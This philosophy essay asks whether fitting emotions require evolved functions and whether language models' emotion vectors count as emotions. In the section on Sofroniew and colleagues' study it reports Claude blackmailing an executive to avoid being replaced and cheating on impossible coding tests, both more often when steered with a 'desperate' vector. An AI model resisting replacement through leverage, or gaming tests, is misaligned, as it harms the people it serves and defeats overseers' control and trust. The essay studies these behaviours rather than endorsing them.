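Scarantino argues that we need functions to explain how emotions can be inappropriate. He compares two submersibles. One is disposed to make a cracking sound when the water pressure passes a certain limit. Engineers designed the other to sound a warning at the same limit. If both go too deep without making their sounds, the second is defective, but nothing inappropriate has happened with the first.

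A mere tendency to avoid things, including harmless ones such as teddy bears, would be like the tendency to crack. Scarantino concludes that the mechanism behind fear must have the function of responding to danger. On a teleosemantic theory, this means that the mechanism represents danger.

The example supports requiring a function, but not an evolved one, because engineers gave the warning device its function. A function could also come from use. Suppose the crew of the first submersible notice that the cracking always comes just before trouble, so they learn to surface when they hear it. When the hull needs repairs, they keep the noisy panel because it has saved them twice. The panel now seems to have the function of warning them, although nobody designed it to.

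The comparison also moves quickly from defects to mistakes. If a whale bumps the second submersible and briefly presses on its sensor, the warning will sound in shallow water. The alarm is false even though the device isn't defective, and fear of a lizard is like this. A theory of fittingness has to explain false alarms from working devices as well as from defective ones, so Scarantino's explanation depends on his theory of representation as well as on function.

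### Fear as an attitude

The philosophers Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni deny that fear has to represent danger to be fitting. They start from the distinction between an attitude and its content. A woman might believe that it will rain tomorrow, or hope that it will, and these are different attitudes to the same content. Her belief is correct if it will rain. Truth is the standard because her attitude is one of believing, and she doesn't also have to think "it is true that it will rain."

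Deonna and Teroni, in *Emotions as Attitudes*, say much the same about emotions. Sharon's aloofness may make Jennifer angry and amuse Franz. On their view, Jennifer and Franz can be responding to exactly the same thing in different ways. Jennifer's anger is fitting if the aloofness is offensive, and Franz's amusement is fitting if it is funny, but neither emotion needs to represent the property that makes it fitting. Deonna and Teroni also point out that representing danger isn't enough for fear, since people can wonder whether something is dangerous, or imagine that it is, without being afraid.

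They describe each emotional attitude as an experience of the body's readiness to act, such as readiness to avoid something in fear or to retaliate in anger. They still have to answer Scarantino's question about the tendency to avoid teddy bears. They could say that fearing something harmless is inappropriate because being ready to avoid it is inappropriate, but they would then have to explain why that readiness is inappropriate.

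In their 2022 article, Deonna and Teroni answer that emotions, like beliefs, respond to evidence. People tend to give up a belief when they find evidence against it. If evidence never affected belief, and belief were just a habit of relying on a claim, it would be hard to see why a false belief was a mistake. Anger similarly tends to arise when there are signs of an offence and to fade when it turns out there was none. In their view, this sensitivity makes anger a way of treating something as offensive, not merely a tendency to be hostile.

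Deonna and Teroni accept that this claim is partly empirical. If researchers found that people in some cultures became hostile only for strategic reasons, and people elsewhere for moral reasons or no consistent reason, the attitude would vary too much to set a standard. Deonna and Teroni set aside theories like Prinz's that appeal to biological function. For their purposes, they need to know how anger responds to evidence now, which researchers could establish without knowing why anger evolved.

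Rossi and Tappolet (2020), in *What kind of evaluative states are emotions?*, object that the main argument for this theory fails to show that emotions don't represent their formal objects. Müller (2017), in *How (Not) to Think of Emotions as Evaluative Attitudes*, denies that the theory can explain how an emotion makes a person aware of something's value. Both objections matter to the theory of emotional awareness, but fear could have a standard of correctness whether or not people become aware of danger through it.

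Scarantino's reply, which matters more here, is that being sensitive to danger isn't the same as trying to track it, and the submersible that cracks is sensitive to pressure. But Deonna and Teroni describe a richer sensitivity. If the first submersible cracks in shallow water because of a weak rivet, further information about the pressure won't make it stop. A frightened swimmer who learns that the shark is a model will usually calm down. Her fear is part of a system that corrects false alarms, so it is natural to call those alarms errors.

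This doesn't work equally well for all fears. Many people stay afraid of flying after learning how safe it is, and the man who is terrified of spoons may never become less afraid. Deonna and Teroni could say that these fears belong to a kind of attitude that normally responds to evidence. But as with the fear that leaves the hiker unable to run, anyone who gives this answer has to identify the kind, and has to do so without appealing to fittingness.

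### What merits fear?

Some philosophers would explain fittingness without appealing to function or representation. Naar argues in *The Fittingness of Emotions* that an emotion is fitting when there are reasons of the right kind for it. For example, someone's impressive career is a reason to admire them. He thinks someone with an unfitting emotion makes a mistake beyond misrepresenting the world. A person might wrongly think that a saucer of mud is valuable without desiring it, and desiring it as well would be a second mistake. Actions can also be fitting without representing anything, as a slap may be when it is retaliation for an insult.

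Mason combines this view with a representational one. In his example, Beatrice accurately represents what she did as a very grave offence but feels only a weak urge to make amends. Despite this accuracy, her guilt seems unfitting. On Mason's account, a fitting emotion must represent its object accurately and motivate the person in a way that the relevant reasons support.

A theory that explains fittingness in terms of reasons has to exclude some of them. If a demon will torture you unless you admire a scoundrel, you have an excellent reason to want to admire him, but he isn't admirable. McHugh and Way, in *Fittingness First*, avoid this problem by taking fittingness as basic and using it to explain reasons. Chappell (2012), in *Fittingness*, also treats it as the basic normative concept. *Reasons or Fittingness First?* (2017) replies that starting with reasons makes it no harder to explain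 value. Neither approach relies on natural selection, so on either one a serious insult could merit anger from someone who had no evolutionary past.

D'Arms's view of danger creates a further difficulty for explanations based on function. He asks how bad and how likely a harm has to be before it counts as a danger. Someone could choke on a cherry, but hardly anyone calls cherries dangerous. A rational alien without emotions would understand probabilities and harms, he suggests, but would see no reason to draw a line at any particular level of risk. D'Arms thinks we draw one because we feel fear, and that calling something dangerous means roughly that it merits fear.

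If D'Arms is right, we can't explain when fear is fitting by saying that its function is to respond to danger, because "danger" already means what it is fitting to fear. A selected-effects theorist would have to describe the danger in other terms, perhaps as a high risk of injury or death. But then fear of losing one's savings or of having an affair discovered would not count as fitting, though such fears often seem to be. The theorist could widen the description to include any serious harm, but D'Arms thinks we can't settle which harms are serious enough without asking what merits fear.

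However, appealing to reasons or to basic fittingness doesn't explain which states can be fitting. A ship's hull may make a cracking sound in deep water, for example, but nobody thinks the water merits that sound. To be fitting, a state must at least be about something, in a sense that doesn't depend on selection, and involve a characteristic way of dealing with it, such as avoiding it or retaliating against it. The state also seems to need the kind of sensitivity to evidence that Deonna and Teroni describe. Without that sensitivity, it would need a function from another source, such as design or learning, to give it a standard.

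The hiker's exact duplicate could meet these conditions without any selected function. When it ran from a man in a bear costume, it was hard to say why the case where he takes off his mask should count for more than the case where he keeps it on. One reason is that the duplicate has more information about the man when the mask is off. If looking closer generally made it less afraid of harmless things and more afraid of things that could hurt it, danger would explain its fear better than size and colour would. Its fear of the man would then be unfitting, even though its fear was never selected to respond to danger.

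## Do language models have states that play the role of emotions?

Companies train some language models to reply as a helpful assistant, which may write that it is glad to help or worried about a user's health. Such remarks are weak evidence of emotion, because a model trained on human writing would probably produce them whatever its internal states. Better evidence would be an internal state that emotional situations trigger and that then changes the model's behavior. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model built by their employer, Anthropic.

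### Finding the "desperate" vector

A model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. Sofroniew and colleagues wanted to know how these activations differ when a text involves a particular emotion. They chose 171 emotion words and had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each, about characters who felt that emotion. They told Claude not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey desperation, for example, through what a character did, said and thought.

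They then ran the stories through the model, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions to get an *emotion vector*. Suppose the activations were two numbers long, averaging (5, 1) in the stories about desperation and (3, 2) across all the stories. The "desperate" vector would be (2, −1). To measure how strongly a new text activates the vector, we multiply each of the text's activations by the matching number in the vector and add the results. Activations of (6, 0) would score 12, and activations of (2, 3) would score 1. Researchers can also *steer* the model by adding or subtracting some of the vector from its activations as it runs.

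Sofroniew and colleagues checked that the vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user wrote that someone was breaking into their flat and their phone was nearly dead, the "afraid" vector became active, though the user never mentioned fear. In another test, they changed only the number in a message about how much Tylenol the user had taken. The "afraid" vector became more active as the dose became dangerous, while the "calm" vector became less active.

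They also tested whether the vectors affect what Claude prefers. They listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people, and asked Claude to choose between them in pairs. They used these choices to give each activity an Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess. Steering with "blissful" while Claude read an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over another half the time, it would choose it about 77 per cent of the time with the "blissful" change and 15 per cent with the "hostile" one.

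### Blackmail and impossible tests

In the best-known experiment, Claude played an email assistant at an invented company. It learned from the company's emails that another AI system would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22 per cent of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5 per cent of the typical size of the activations, raised the rate to 72 per cent. At the same strength, subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced the rate to 0 per cent. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of the model because the finished one too often recognised that the scenario was a test.

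They also gave Claude programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Claude cheated in about 5 per cent of trials when they subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70 per cent when they added it. When they subtracted "calm", Claude wrote in capitals as it cheated, and its text included questions about whether it was supposed to cheat. When they added "desperate", its reasoning could look quite composed even though it cheated more often, so the vector did more than make the text sound emotional.

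Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model has *functional emotions*, which they define as "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after humans under the influence of an emotion", produced by internal representations of emotion concepts. They claim that these representations help cause the model's behaviour. They don't claim that the model feels anything, that it works as human brains do, or that emotion vectors are the only cause of blackmail or cheating. They also expect that the same method would find vectors for hunger or physical soreness, so finding a "desperate" vector isn't remarkable in itself.

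This definition is easier to satisfy than most definitions of emotion in people and animals. An actor's performance of grief might satisfy it. A stricter test is whether the states have the four emotion primitives that researchers look for in flies and mice.

### The four primitives in a language model

*Persistence* is the most doubtful. The vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is about to produce. If Claude writes a story in the middle of a conversation, the vectors follow the character's emotions and may then return to the assistant's. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find a lasting record of a speaker's mood by training a classifier on dialogues in which some speakers hid their feelings. The classifier did well on similar dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content.

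The model computes its activations afresh for each token, but it can use stored results from earlier tokens through attention. In one test, a user said their marriage was going well in one version and badly in the other, then described an anniversary party in identical words. The later layers still differed during the description, and activation for "happy" was much higher just before the reply in the first version. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) also found that traces of the user's original emotion persisted in two small models. These traces faded over a long reply, with anger and fear lasting longest.

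Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that persistence may be the wrong requirement for a system that can look things up when it needs them. This seems right if the objection is only that no single set of numbers stays active. But a fly stays off its food after the shadow that frightened it has gone, whereas a model can still consult the bad news in a conversation. A fairer comparison would be to delete the news from the transcript, keep everything after it, and see whether the model still behaved differently. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) reports that emotional biases build up over an agent's successive decisions, but this could happen without any lasting state if early decisions limit later ones.

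*Scalability* has better support. "Afraid" rises with the dose of Tylenol, and cheating rises with the amount of "desperate". Adding a little "angry" increased blackmail, but adding a lot reduced it, because Claude told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. This doesn't count against scalability, since a mouse may also switch from freezing to running as it becomes more frightened.

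The evidence for *valence* is mixed. The dimension along which the vectors vary most correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. But a system could represent joy as pleasant without being in a pleasant state. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found a correlation of 0.72 in a version of Google's Gemma 2 not trained as an assistant. Even Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent single tokens without any context, gave 0.48. Much of this structure therefore seems to come from how people use emotion words.

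Researchers look for approach and withdrawal as signs of emotion in animals. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) finds little evidence that the vectors motivate a model to seek more of some things and less of others. Sofroniew and colleagues never steered along the pleasantness dimension, and steering toward "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail. In their experiment on preferences, steering toward pleasant emotions did make Claude choose an activity more often. But they steered while Claude was reading about the activity, which may have made the activity seem more attractive without putting Claude in a more pleasant state.

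Williams also discusses an experiment by Ren and colleagues, who gave models a tool for ending conversations. Models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation that, by their own reports, made them less happy. This resembles withdrawal, but the effect was much stronger in some models than in others. A model might instead end a conversation because it judges the topic inappropriate.

*Generalization* is the clearest of the four. An eviction notice, a failed test and a shrinking allowance of tokens can all activate "desperate", which affects both blackmail and cheating. The effects can also carry over to unrelated tasks. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) extracted a fear vector from a model's responses to emotional scenes that contained no damaged buildings, then added it while the model judged photographs of 65 buildings after earthquakes. With the vector added, the model identified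 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings as unsafe, up from 10. A happiness vector and random vectors had no significant effect.

The model needed less evidence to call a building unsafe, but it did not get better at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones. Zhou's figures imply that it also wrongly called about 10 of the other 28 buildings unsafe, up from none. Fear makes people more cautious in much the same way. But nearly all of the effect came from steering the stage at which the model described the photographs, so the vector may have added the idea of danger to what the model saw without putting the model into anything like a state of fear.

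Removing vectors is another way to test what they do. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed eight emotion vectors from two small models that were classifying tweets as positive or negative. This lowered the models' accuracy by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random directions of matched size did. With sentences from film reviews, the extra drop was smaller and could have been due to chance. Khan and colleagues caution that the vectors may share information about good and bad with many other directions, so their effects needn't come from a specifically emotional mechanism.

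### Does the emotion change how the model thinks?

Goldenberg and Gross accept that an emotion needs neither a body nor a conscious feeling, but they don't think Sofroniew and colleagues have found emotions. In their view, the two core functions of emotions are to interpret situations and to reorganise how the mind works. A frightened person's attention narrows, her decisions speed up and her motives change, and these changes last for the whole episode.

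Goldenberg and Gross give Claude partial credit for interpretation. They object that human emotions produce variable patterns in the brain, whereas a single consistent vector for fear looks more like knowledge of what the word means. This objection is weak because each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and such an average doesn't show that every frightening text produces the same activations.

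Their second, more serious objection is that the network has a fixed structure, and that its emotion representations affect the output only as any other feature of the text would. They see no narrowing of attention, no faster decisions and no lasting change in how the model weighs information.

A system can reorganise while its structure stays fixed. The hiker's brain has almost exactly the same wiring just before and just after she sees the bear, but its parts affect each other differently because their activity has changed. How much a language model draws on each earlier token also depends on its current activations, so an emotion vector could change what it attends to. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), a classifier could predict the emotional tone of a passage from a model's attention patterns alone. That isn't yet evidence of reorganisation, because passages with different tones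 also contain different words. Researchers would need to keep the words the same, steer the model with the "afraid" vector, and see whether attention shifted towards the threat.

Speed is harder to compare, because a model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token. But it can write a longer or shorter chain of reasoning before it acts. If steering with "afraid" reliably shortened the reasoning before a decision, that would be a reasonable counterpart of a frightened person's haste.

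Some results already show changes in how a model reaches decisions, not only in its tone, which is part of what Goldenberg and Gross ask for. Steering with "desperate" changed which strategy Claude used on the programming tasks, even when its reasoning looked calm. Zhou's vector changed how much evidence a model needed. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), prompts designed to induce fear often made models extremely reluctant to gamble, and in some settings one model almost never did.

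Goldenberg and Gross also ask for several changes that occur together and last, which the evidence doesn't show. Williams points out that in people and animals, unpleasant moods bias attention, memory and the interpretation of ambiguous signals, and make losses matter more. Neither Sofroniew and colleagues nor the two other studies Williams assesses tested for any of these effects. *Functional Emotion Without Character* similarly concludes that the experiments show the vectors affect behaviour but not that they coordinate appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act. Goldenberg and Gross are therefore right that Sofroniew and colleagues' paper doesn't establish this kind of reorganisation, but they have not shown that the model lacks it.

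### Three jobs for one vector

On Cummins's analysis, a state's function depends on which capacity of the whole system we want to explain. For human fear, the obvious candidate is self-protection. A language model has at least three capacities we might want to explain, and "desperate" may contribute to all of them.

The first capacity is predicting human text. Desperate people write differently from calm ones, so a state that represents desperation helps a model predict what comes next. In the blackmail scenario, activation of the "desperate" vector rises sharply when Claude reads an email in which the executive begs a colleague to keep his affair secret. If the vector corresponds to anyone's emotion here, it is the executive's. Relative to this capacity, the vector's function is to carry information about what a desperate person would write, which doesn't make it an emotion. Similarly, a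 hostage negotiator may predict a kidnapper's next move by recognising how desperate he is, but the brain state that represents his desperation doesn't make her desperate.

The second capacity is portraying a character. Anthropic trains the model to write the replies of an assistant called Claude, and the "desperate" vector makes this character act as a desperate person might. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. The definition of functional emotions fits this analysis best, because it requires behaviour modelled on human behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues add that nobody should dismiss the vectors as "just" character simulation, since the model does its work by playing this character. Playing a character also doesn't reduce the harm the model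 can do, for example by writing a blackmail email.

On this analysis, the desperation would belong to the character, and whether it is real depends on what the character is. If the assistant is a fiction that the model maintains, its desperation is like Hamlet's grief, which affects every performance even if nobody is grieving. Williams describes another view, defended by Beckmann and Butlin, that mental states in AI systems would belong to the characters that the models bring about. On that view, the character would have the emotion, and a model could end one emotion and start another by switching characters. Williams leans towards the fictional reading, partly because a small set of activations seems to control which character the model plays, much as an actor keeps a role in mind.

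The third capacity is regulating the system's own problem-solving. During the impossible programming tasks, the "desperate" state became more active as attempts failed and less active once a trick passed the tests. It also became active in a long programming session, when Claude noticed how many tokens it had used and decided to be more efficient. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust takes the second case to show that the state usefully guided Claude's behaviour. If so, "desperate" works rather like Simon's interrupt system, by signalling that the current approach is failing and making the system look for another. The emotion would then belong to the system solving the problem, whichever character it plays.

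This analysis comes closest to the definitions that theorists apply to animals, on which an emotion helps control what the animal does about its own situation. But Rust's example supports the analysis only weakly, because Sofroniew and colleagues observed the vector in that session without steering it. The steering experiments on impossible tasks don't show that "desperate" helps either, since no honest approach could have worked.

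### An emotion or a situation?

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the "desperate" vector may track a situation rather than an emotion, namely one in which an agent is running out of options. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector extracted from stories about desperate people would pick them up.

Peiris discusses a case in which a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose while the model's attempts failed, dropped when it settled on a trivial approach, and rose briefly when it doubted that this would work. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented a proof that was wrong. Peiris thinks this is odd if the vectors are emotions, because the model had achieved nothing. But people are often delighted with proofs that turn out to be wrong.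 Emotions respond to how a situation seems, and the problem may have seemed solved to the model.

A state can track a situation and still be an emotion, as fear tracks danger. If a state responds to shrinking options, interrupts the current plan and pushes the system towards extreme measures, then on a causal-role definition it may be desperation, whatever we call the situation it tracks. Peiris's proposal matters more if some other state controls the behaviour and the emotion vector merely resembles that state. To test this, Peiris suggests checking whether internal features connected with cheating become active before the "desperate" vector's activation rises. If they do, desperation probably doesn't set off the cheating.

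Similar experiments could help separate the three jobs. For example, researchers could give a model hard but solvable problems and watch for the results in the table.

| Possible result | Predicting text | Portraying a character | Regulating problem-solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" rises when the model reads about someone else's failures | Expected | Not required | Not required |
| It rises with the model's own failures even when the model plays someone who doesn't care about failing | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |
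| Suppressing it makes the model stick with failing approaches for longer, whichever character it plays | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |

Sofroniew and colleagues have already found the first result. They also found one set of vectors for whoever is speaking and another for the other speaker, and both sets work the same way for the user, the assistant and invented people. This supports the first analysis but doesn't exclude the others, because one state can do several jobs. Humans probably also use some of the same brain mechanisms for their own emotions and for other people's.

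The best evidence for regulation comes from a different vector. Williams describes how Han and colleagues trained a small model to navigate mazes, then identified a direction in its activations that separated success from failure. The same direction tracked whether the model had answered unrelated questions correctly. Steering towards failure made the model less confident in its answers and more likely to interrupt its own reasoning, sometimes in endless loops of self-doubt. Steering had the same effects on a copy that had not been trained on mazes, so the maze training had used something already in the model.

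Even this direction may only be an estimate of how well things are going, just as a chess player can know she is losing without being upset. It also lines up only weakly with the pleasantness dimension of the emotion vectors (their similarity is 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). If language models have a state that regulates their problem-solving as emotions regulate ours, it may not be the one researchers find by looking for human emotion words.

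## Does training give an AI system a selection history?

Premise 3 of the argument from history is that evolutionary selection did not shape AI systems. Taken literally, this is true, but the argument works only if AI systems have no history that could give their states functions. If training is such a history, the argument fails however we read "evolutionary selection". If the phrase covers only natural selection among organisms, training is a counterexample to premise 2, that nothing else gives a state a function. If it also covers training, premise 3 is false.

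### How training changes a network

Engineers usually start with a network whose weights are random numbers. In *pretraining*, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm works out, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it slightly would have made the actual next token more probable, then adjusts each weight a little in that direction. The algorithm repeats this process, called *gradient descent*, over an enormous amount of text.

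*Reinforcement learning* gives the network a score, called a reward, for its output instead of showing it the correct answer. In one common version, people rank several replies to the same prompt, and a second network learns to predict their rankings. An algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce more replies that the second network rates highly. Engineers can also reward a model for completing a task, such as writing a program that passes its tests.

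### One network instead of a population

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that learning from feedback can give rise to functions much as natural selection does. In both processes, something with changeable features receives inputs from an environment and produces outputs that affect it, and feedback determines which features last. One of his examples is AlexNet, a network that engineers trained to sort images into 1,000 categories. Suppose one pattern of activity in AlexNet occurs when the image shows a panda, and makes the network answer "panda". Training preserved the weights that link this pattern to the answer because the pattern occurred when the image showed a panda. In Butlin's view, a feature that training has stabilised has the function of producing whatever effect stabilised it.

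Butlin admits the analogy is imperfect, because natural selection acts on populations and learning acts on single systems. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, likewise think that language models clearly undergo something like learning, but that it is less clear whether they undergo selection. They suggest that engineers' design choices might count as selection, as with any artefact. But they don't rely on this, because on theories like Shea's, learning can supply functions by itself.

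| Process | What varies | What lasts | Are there rivals? | Which effects matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Inherited traits | Traits whose bearers leave more offspring | Yes, a population | Effects on survival and reproduction |
| Gradient descent in pretraining | One network's weights, from step to step | Weights that predict text well | No, only successive versions of one network | Effects on prediction error |
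| Reinforcement learning | The outputs a network produces | Tendencies to produce outputs that score well | Rival outputs, but usually one network | Effects on reward |
| Engineers choosing between models | Whole models | Models that engineers keep and build on | Yes, but usually few | Effects on test results and use |

Without rival networks, new features arise differently in training than in natural selection. Freezing spread among the invented prey animals because those that froze survived more often. Gradient descent calculates what a small change to a weight would do, rather than building networks with higher and lower weights and comparing their predictions. So when the algorithm first raises a weight, it does so because of an effect that the higher weight has not yet had.

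Training resembles natural selection more closely in how it maintains features than in how it first produces them. Once a weight has risen, it has actual effects on the error, and the algorithm lowers it again if those effects are bad. If the weight then stays much the same for a million steps, it may do so because the algorithm would have corrected any change that made predictions worse. Selection maintains an ostrich's wings for balance and display in quite a similar way.

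Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection, because a model can produce different replies to the same prompt and the better ones shape its later behavior. Choosing between whole models is closer still. But *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats heredity, variation and selection among models as separate assumptions that don't follow from how each model learns. Heredity is the most doubtful of the three for emotion-like states. A model that starts from its predecessor's weights can inherit its internal states, but one that starts from random weights inherits mainly a design and some of the training data.

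Garson's theory counts differential retention as selection only if the rivals affect each other through a shared resource. The units in a single network may qualify, because once one unit has corrected an error, little error remains to strengthen another unit that would have done the same job. But treating error as a resource stretches the meaning of the word.

On Millikan's theory, weights can have functions even if gradient descent isn't a form of selection. A new pattern on a chameleon's skin derives its function from the mechanism that produced it. Weights could likewise derive a function from the training algorithm, which engineers designed to produce weights that work well.

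### A unit that nothing reads

Even if weights acquire functions by reducing errors, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* suggests, some parts of a successful network may contribute nothing.

Suppose a small network reads messages sent to a helpline and should produce a warning when the writer is in danger. Unit D responds to signs of danger with strength *u*. It passes its activity to the output, which produces the warning, and also to a spare unit, S, which isn't connected to anything else. When a writer is in danger, D, S and the warning all have strength *u*. The warning should have strength 1, so the error is (1 − *u*)². If *u* starts at 0.2 and the algorithm halves the gap between *u* and 1 at each step, training goes like this:

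| Step | Activity of D | Strength of warning | Activity of S | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

Training raised *u* only because D drives the warning. S came along with D, as the slow heart came along with freezing. Disconnecting S would change nothing, but the warning would stop without D. Someone who recorded only the units' activity would miss this difference and conclude that both had learned to detect danger.

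Disconnecting a unit shows what it does now. To learn why training kept it, researchers would also need to know what it did during training. In this example, they could check the algorithm's calculations, in which S never contributed to any change in *u*.

Gradient descent alone does not remove a useless connection like the one from D to S, so engineers often add *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Suppose it removes a tenth of both *u* and the connection to S each time. Gradient descent keeps raising *u* to reduce the error, so *u* settles at about 0.83, but after 20 steps the connection to S retains only 12 per cent of its original strength. Useless connections therefore degenerate quickly, as Griffiths expected useless traits to do over a longer period. A connection that stays strong has probably been useful.

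Large networks make it harder to tell which states training retained for their effects. Landau and Keren describe a proof that as models grow, so does the number of chance correlations between their activations and any property a researcher might study. A pattern that correlates with fear in a text might therefore be there because it helped, because it came along with something that helped, or by coincidence. The "desperate" vector in Claude isn't like S, because steering with it changes what the model does. This is evidence that the vector has a causal role now, but it doesn't establish that training kept the vector for those effects.

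### Probable words and true ones

Even when training retains a state for its effects, it may not be obvious which effect mattered. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* describes a case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, few people hear about it, and a model goes on answering "Warsaw". The answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write. Pretraining stabilised the answer because it was probable, so a model with no further training has made no mistake. Human feedback can stabilise answers because they are true, so a model trained this way can be wrong about Poland's capital.

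Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar distinction between a model's "proximate" function of predicting the next token and "ultimate" functions such as describing the world correctly. They think human feedback can supply an ultimate function when people rate replies for honesty. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also suggests that functions directed at the world are hard to find in pretraining. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* is more sceptical about feedback, and argues that it directs a model's representations towards human beliefs instead of the world. Which description is better seems to depend on whether the people giving feedback check the facts. If they look up the capital of Poland before rating an answer, the truth affects what the model learns, but if they rely on memory, only their beliefs affect it.

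Likewise, feedback can tie a state that resembles fear to danger only if the feedback depends on whether danger is present, as with the girl's fear of dogs. When people rate replies to an invented message about a burglar, nobody is in danger, and the raters may prefer the reply that sounds suitably concerned. Training would then give the state the function of responding to descriptions of danger. By contrast, when a model's program fails its tests, the feedback depends on a real failure.

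Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that a model can acquire temporary functions without any change in its weights. A user might list several colour names with their numerical codes and ask for the code of another colour. The examples then set a standard for the answer. If this is enough, even the network that a random number generator produced could acquire functions for the length of a conversation. This may be learning, but it isn't selection, since the model has not yet tried any answers in that conversation and so nothing has lasted because of its effects.

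### What would "desperate" have been selected for?

Pretraining favours internal distinctions that improve prediction, and Dalla Riva shows how to calculate the benefit. Suppose desperate people wrote half the letters in a collection, ending nine in ten with "please" and the rest with "thanks". Calm people wrote the other half, with the proportions reversed. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of writer can reduce its average error on the last word to about 0.47 bits. A model that treats them alike has to give each word a probability of one half, and its average error is 1 bit, so representing desperation reduces the average error by about 0.53 bits.

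Now suppose that novelists wrote some of the desperate letters for desperate characters, and that the words are equally probable in the real and fictional letters. Distinguishing real desperation from fiction then doesn't improve prediction. According to Dalla Riva, the simplest model that predicts as well as possible preserves all and only the distinctions that affect the next token in the training texts. Real training may fall short of this ideal, but Dalla Riva's claim suggests that pretraining would select a "desperate" state for carrying information about how desperate people write, whether or not anyone was desperate.

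That would be a selected-effects function but not an emotional one. Pumping blood is a selected-effects function of the heart, and it isn't an emotion. To have the function of an emotion, the state would at least need to have persisted because of how it guided the system's own behavior.

Natural selection shaped the emotions of the people who wrote the training texts, but a case that Butlin discusses counts against the idea that the model inherits some of that history. Suppose one system learns to play a game from the consequences of its moves, and engineers then train a second system to copy those moves. The copied moves work just as well, but the second system learned them because they matched the first system's moves, not because they worked. Butlin concludes that only the first system is an agent. Similarly, a pretrained model might reproduce the way desperate people abandon a failing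 plan, but training would have kept this pattern because it matched the text, not because abandoning the plan helped.

Reinforcement learning can select a state for guiding conduct, because a system's actions affect the situation it faces next. Butlin describes a program that learned to play Atari games from the score. A move that earns no points can still become more likely if it leads to a position where the program can score. Suppose a programming agent learns by the same method. It gets 10 points for a working program and nothing for switching to a new approach, and it multiplies the value of a reward one step away by 0.9. If switching leads straight to a working program, the estimated value of switching rises towards 9. Language models usually learn by other methods, but these can also reinforce an early step that leads to a later success. If a state made the agent switch whenever its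 attempts kept failing, training might retain the state because it had that effect. The state's function would then closely resemble that of Simon's interrupt system.

Butlin argued in 2022 that models trained only to predict text are not agents, because during training their outputs don't affect their later inputs. This reasoning doesn't apply to models that engineers also train on tasks with many steps. Looking back in 2026 at *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that training after pretraining has become increasingly central to what language models can do. But if cheating passes the tests and passing them earns the reward, this training might select the "desperate" state because it makes the model cheat, rather than because it makes the model switch approach.

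The state might also have begun with one function and acquired another. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children started playing with it, and the manufacturer then added colours and moulds to suit that use. Hollowell found a similar arrangement of emotion vectors in a model without assistant training, so pretraining probably produces such vectors first. Later training could then give the "desperate" vector a new function, but only if training kept or altered the vector because of how the vector guided the model.

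Researchers could investigate this more directly than biologists can investigate the origins of fear. If engineers save copies of a network throughout its training, researchers could see when the "desperate" vector began to affect the reward. Biologists can't repeat the evolution of mammals without fear, but researchers could repeat the training while suppressing the vector and see whether the model learned to abandon failing approaches more slowly.

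### Functions that come from use

An artefact's functions may depend on the purposes of the people who make and use it rather than on its history. But engineers don't design the individual states of a neural network and often don't know what those states do. *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (Hurshman, 2024) concludes that the components of such networks have no functions derived from anyone's intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

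*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, replies that intentions can give components functions indirectly. A system has a *deployment function* if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A component's deployment function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's deployment function. Ancient Roman concrete, for example, lasts well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans did not know this, but on this account the minerals had the function of forming those structures, because that helped the concrete do what the Romans used it for.

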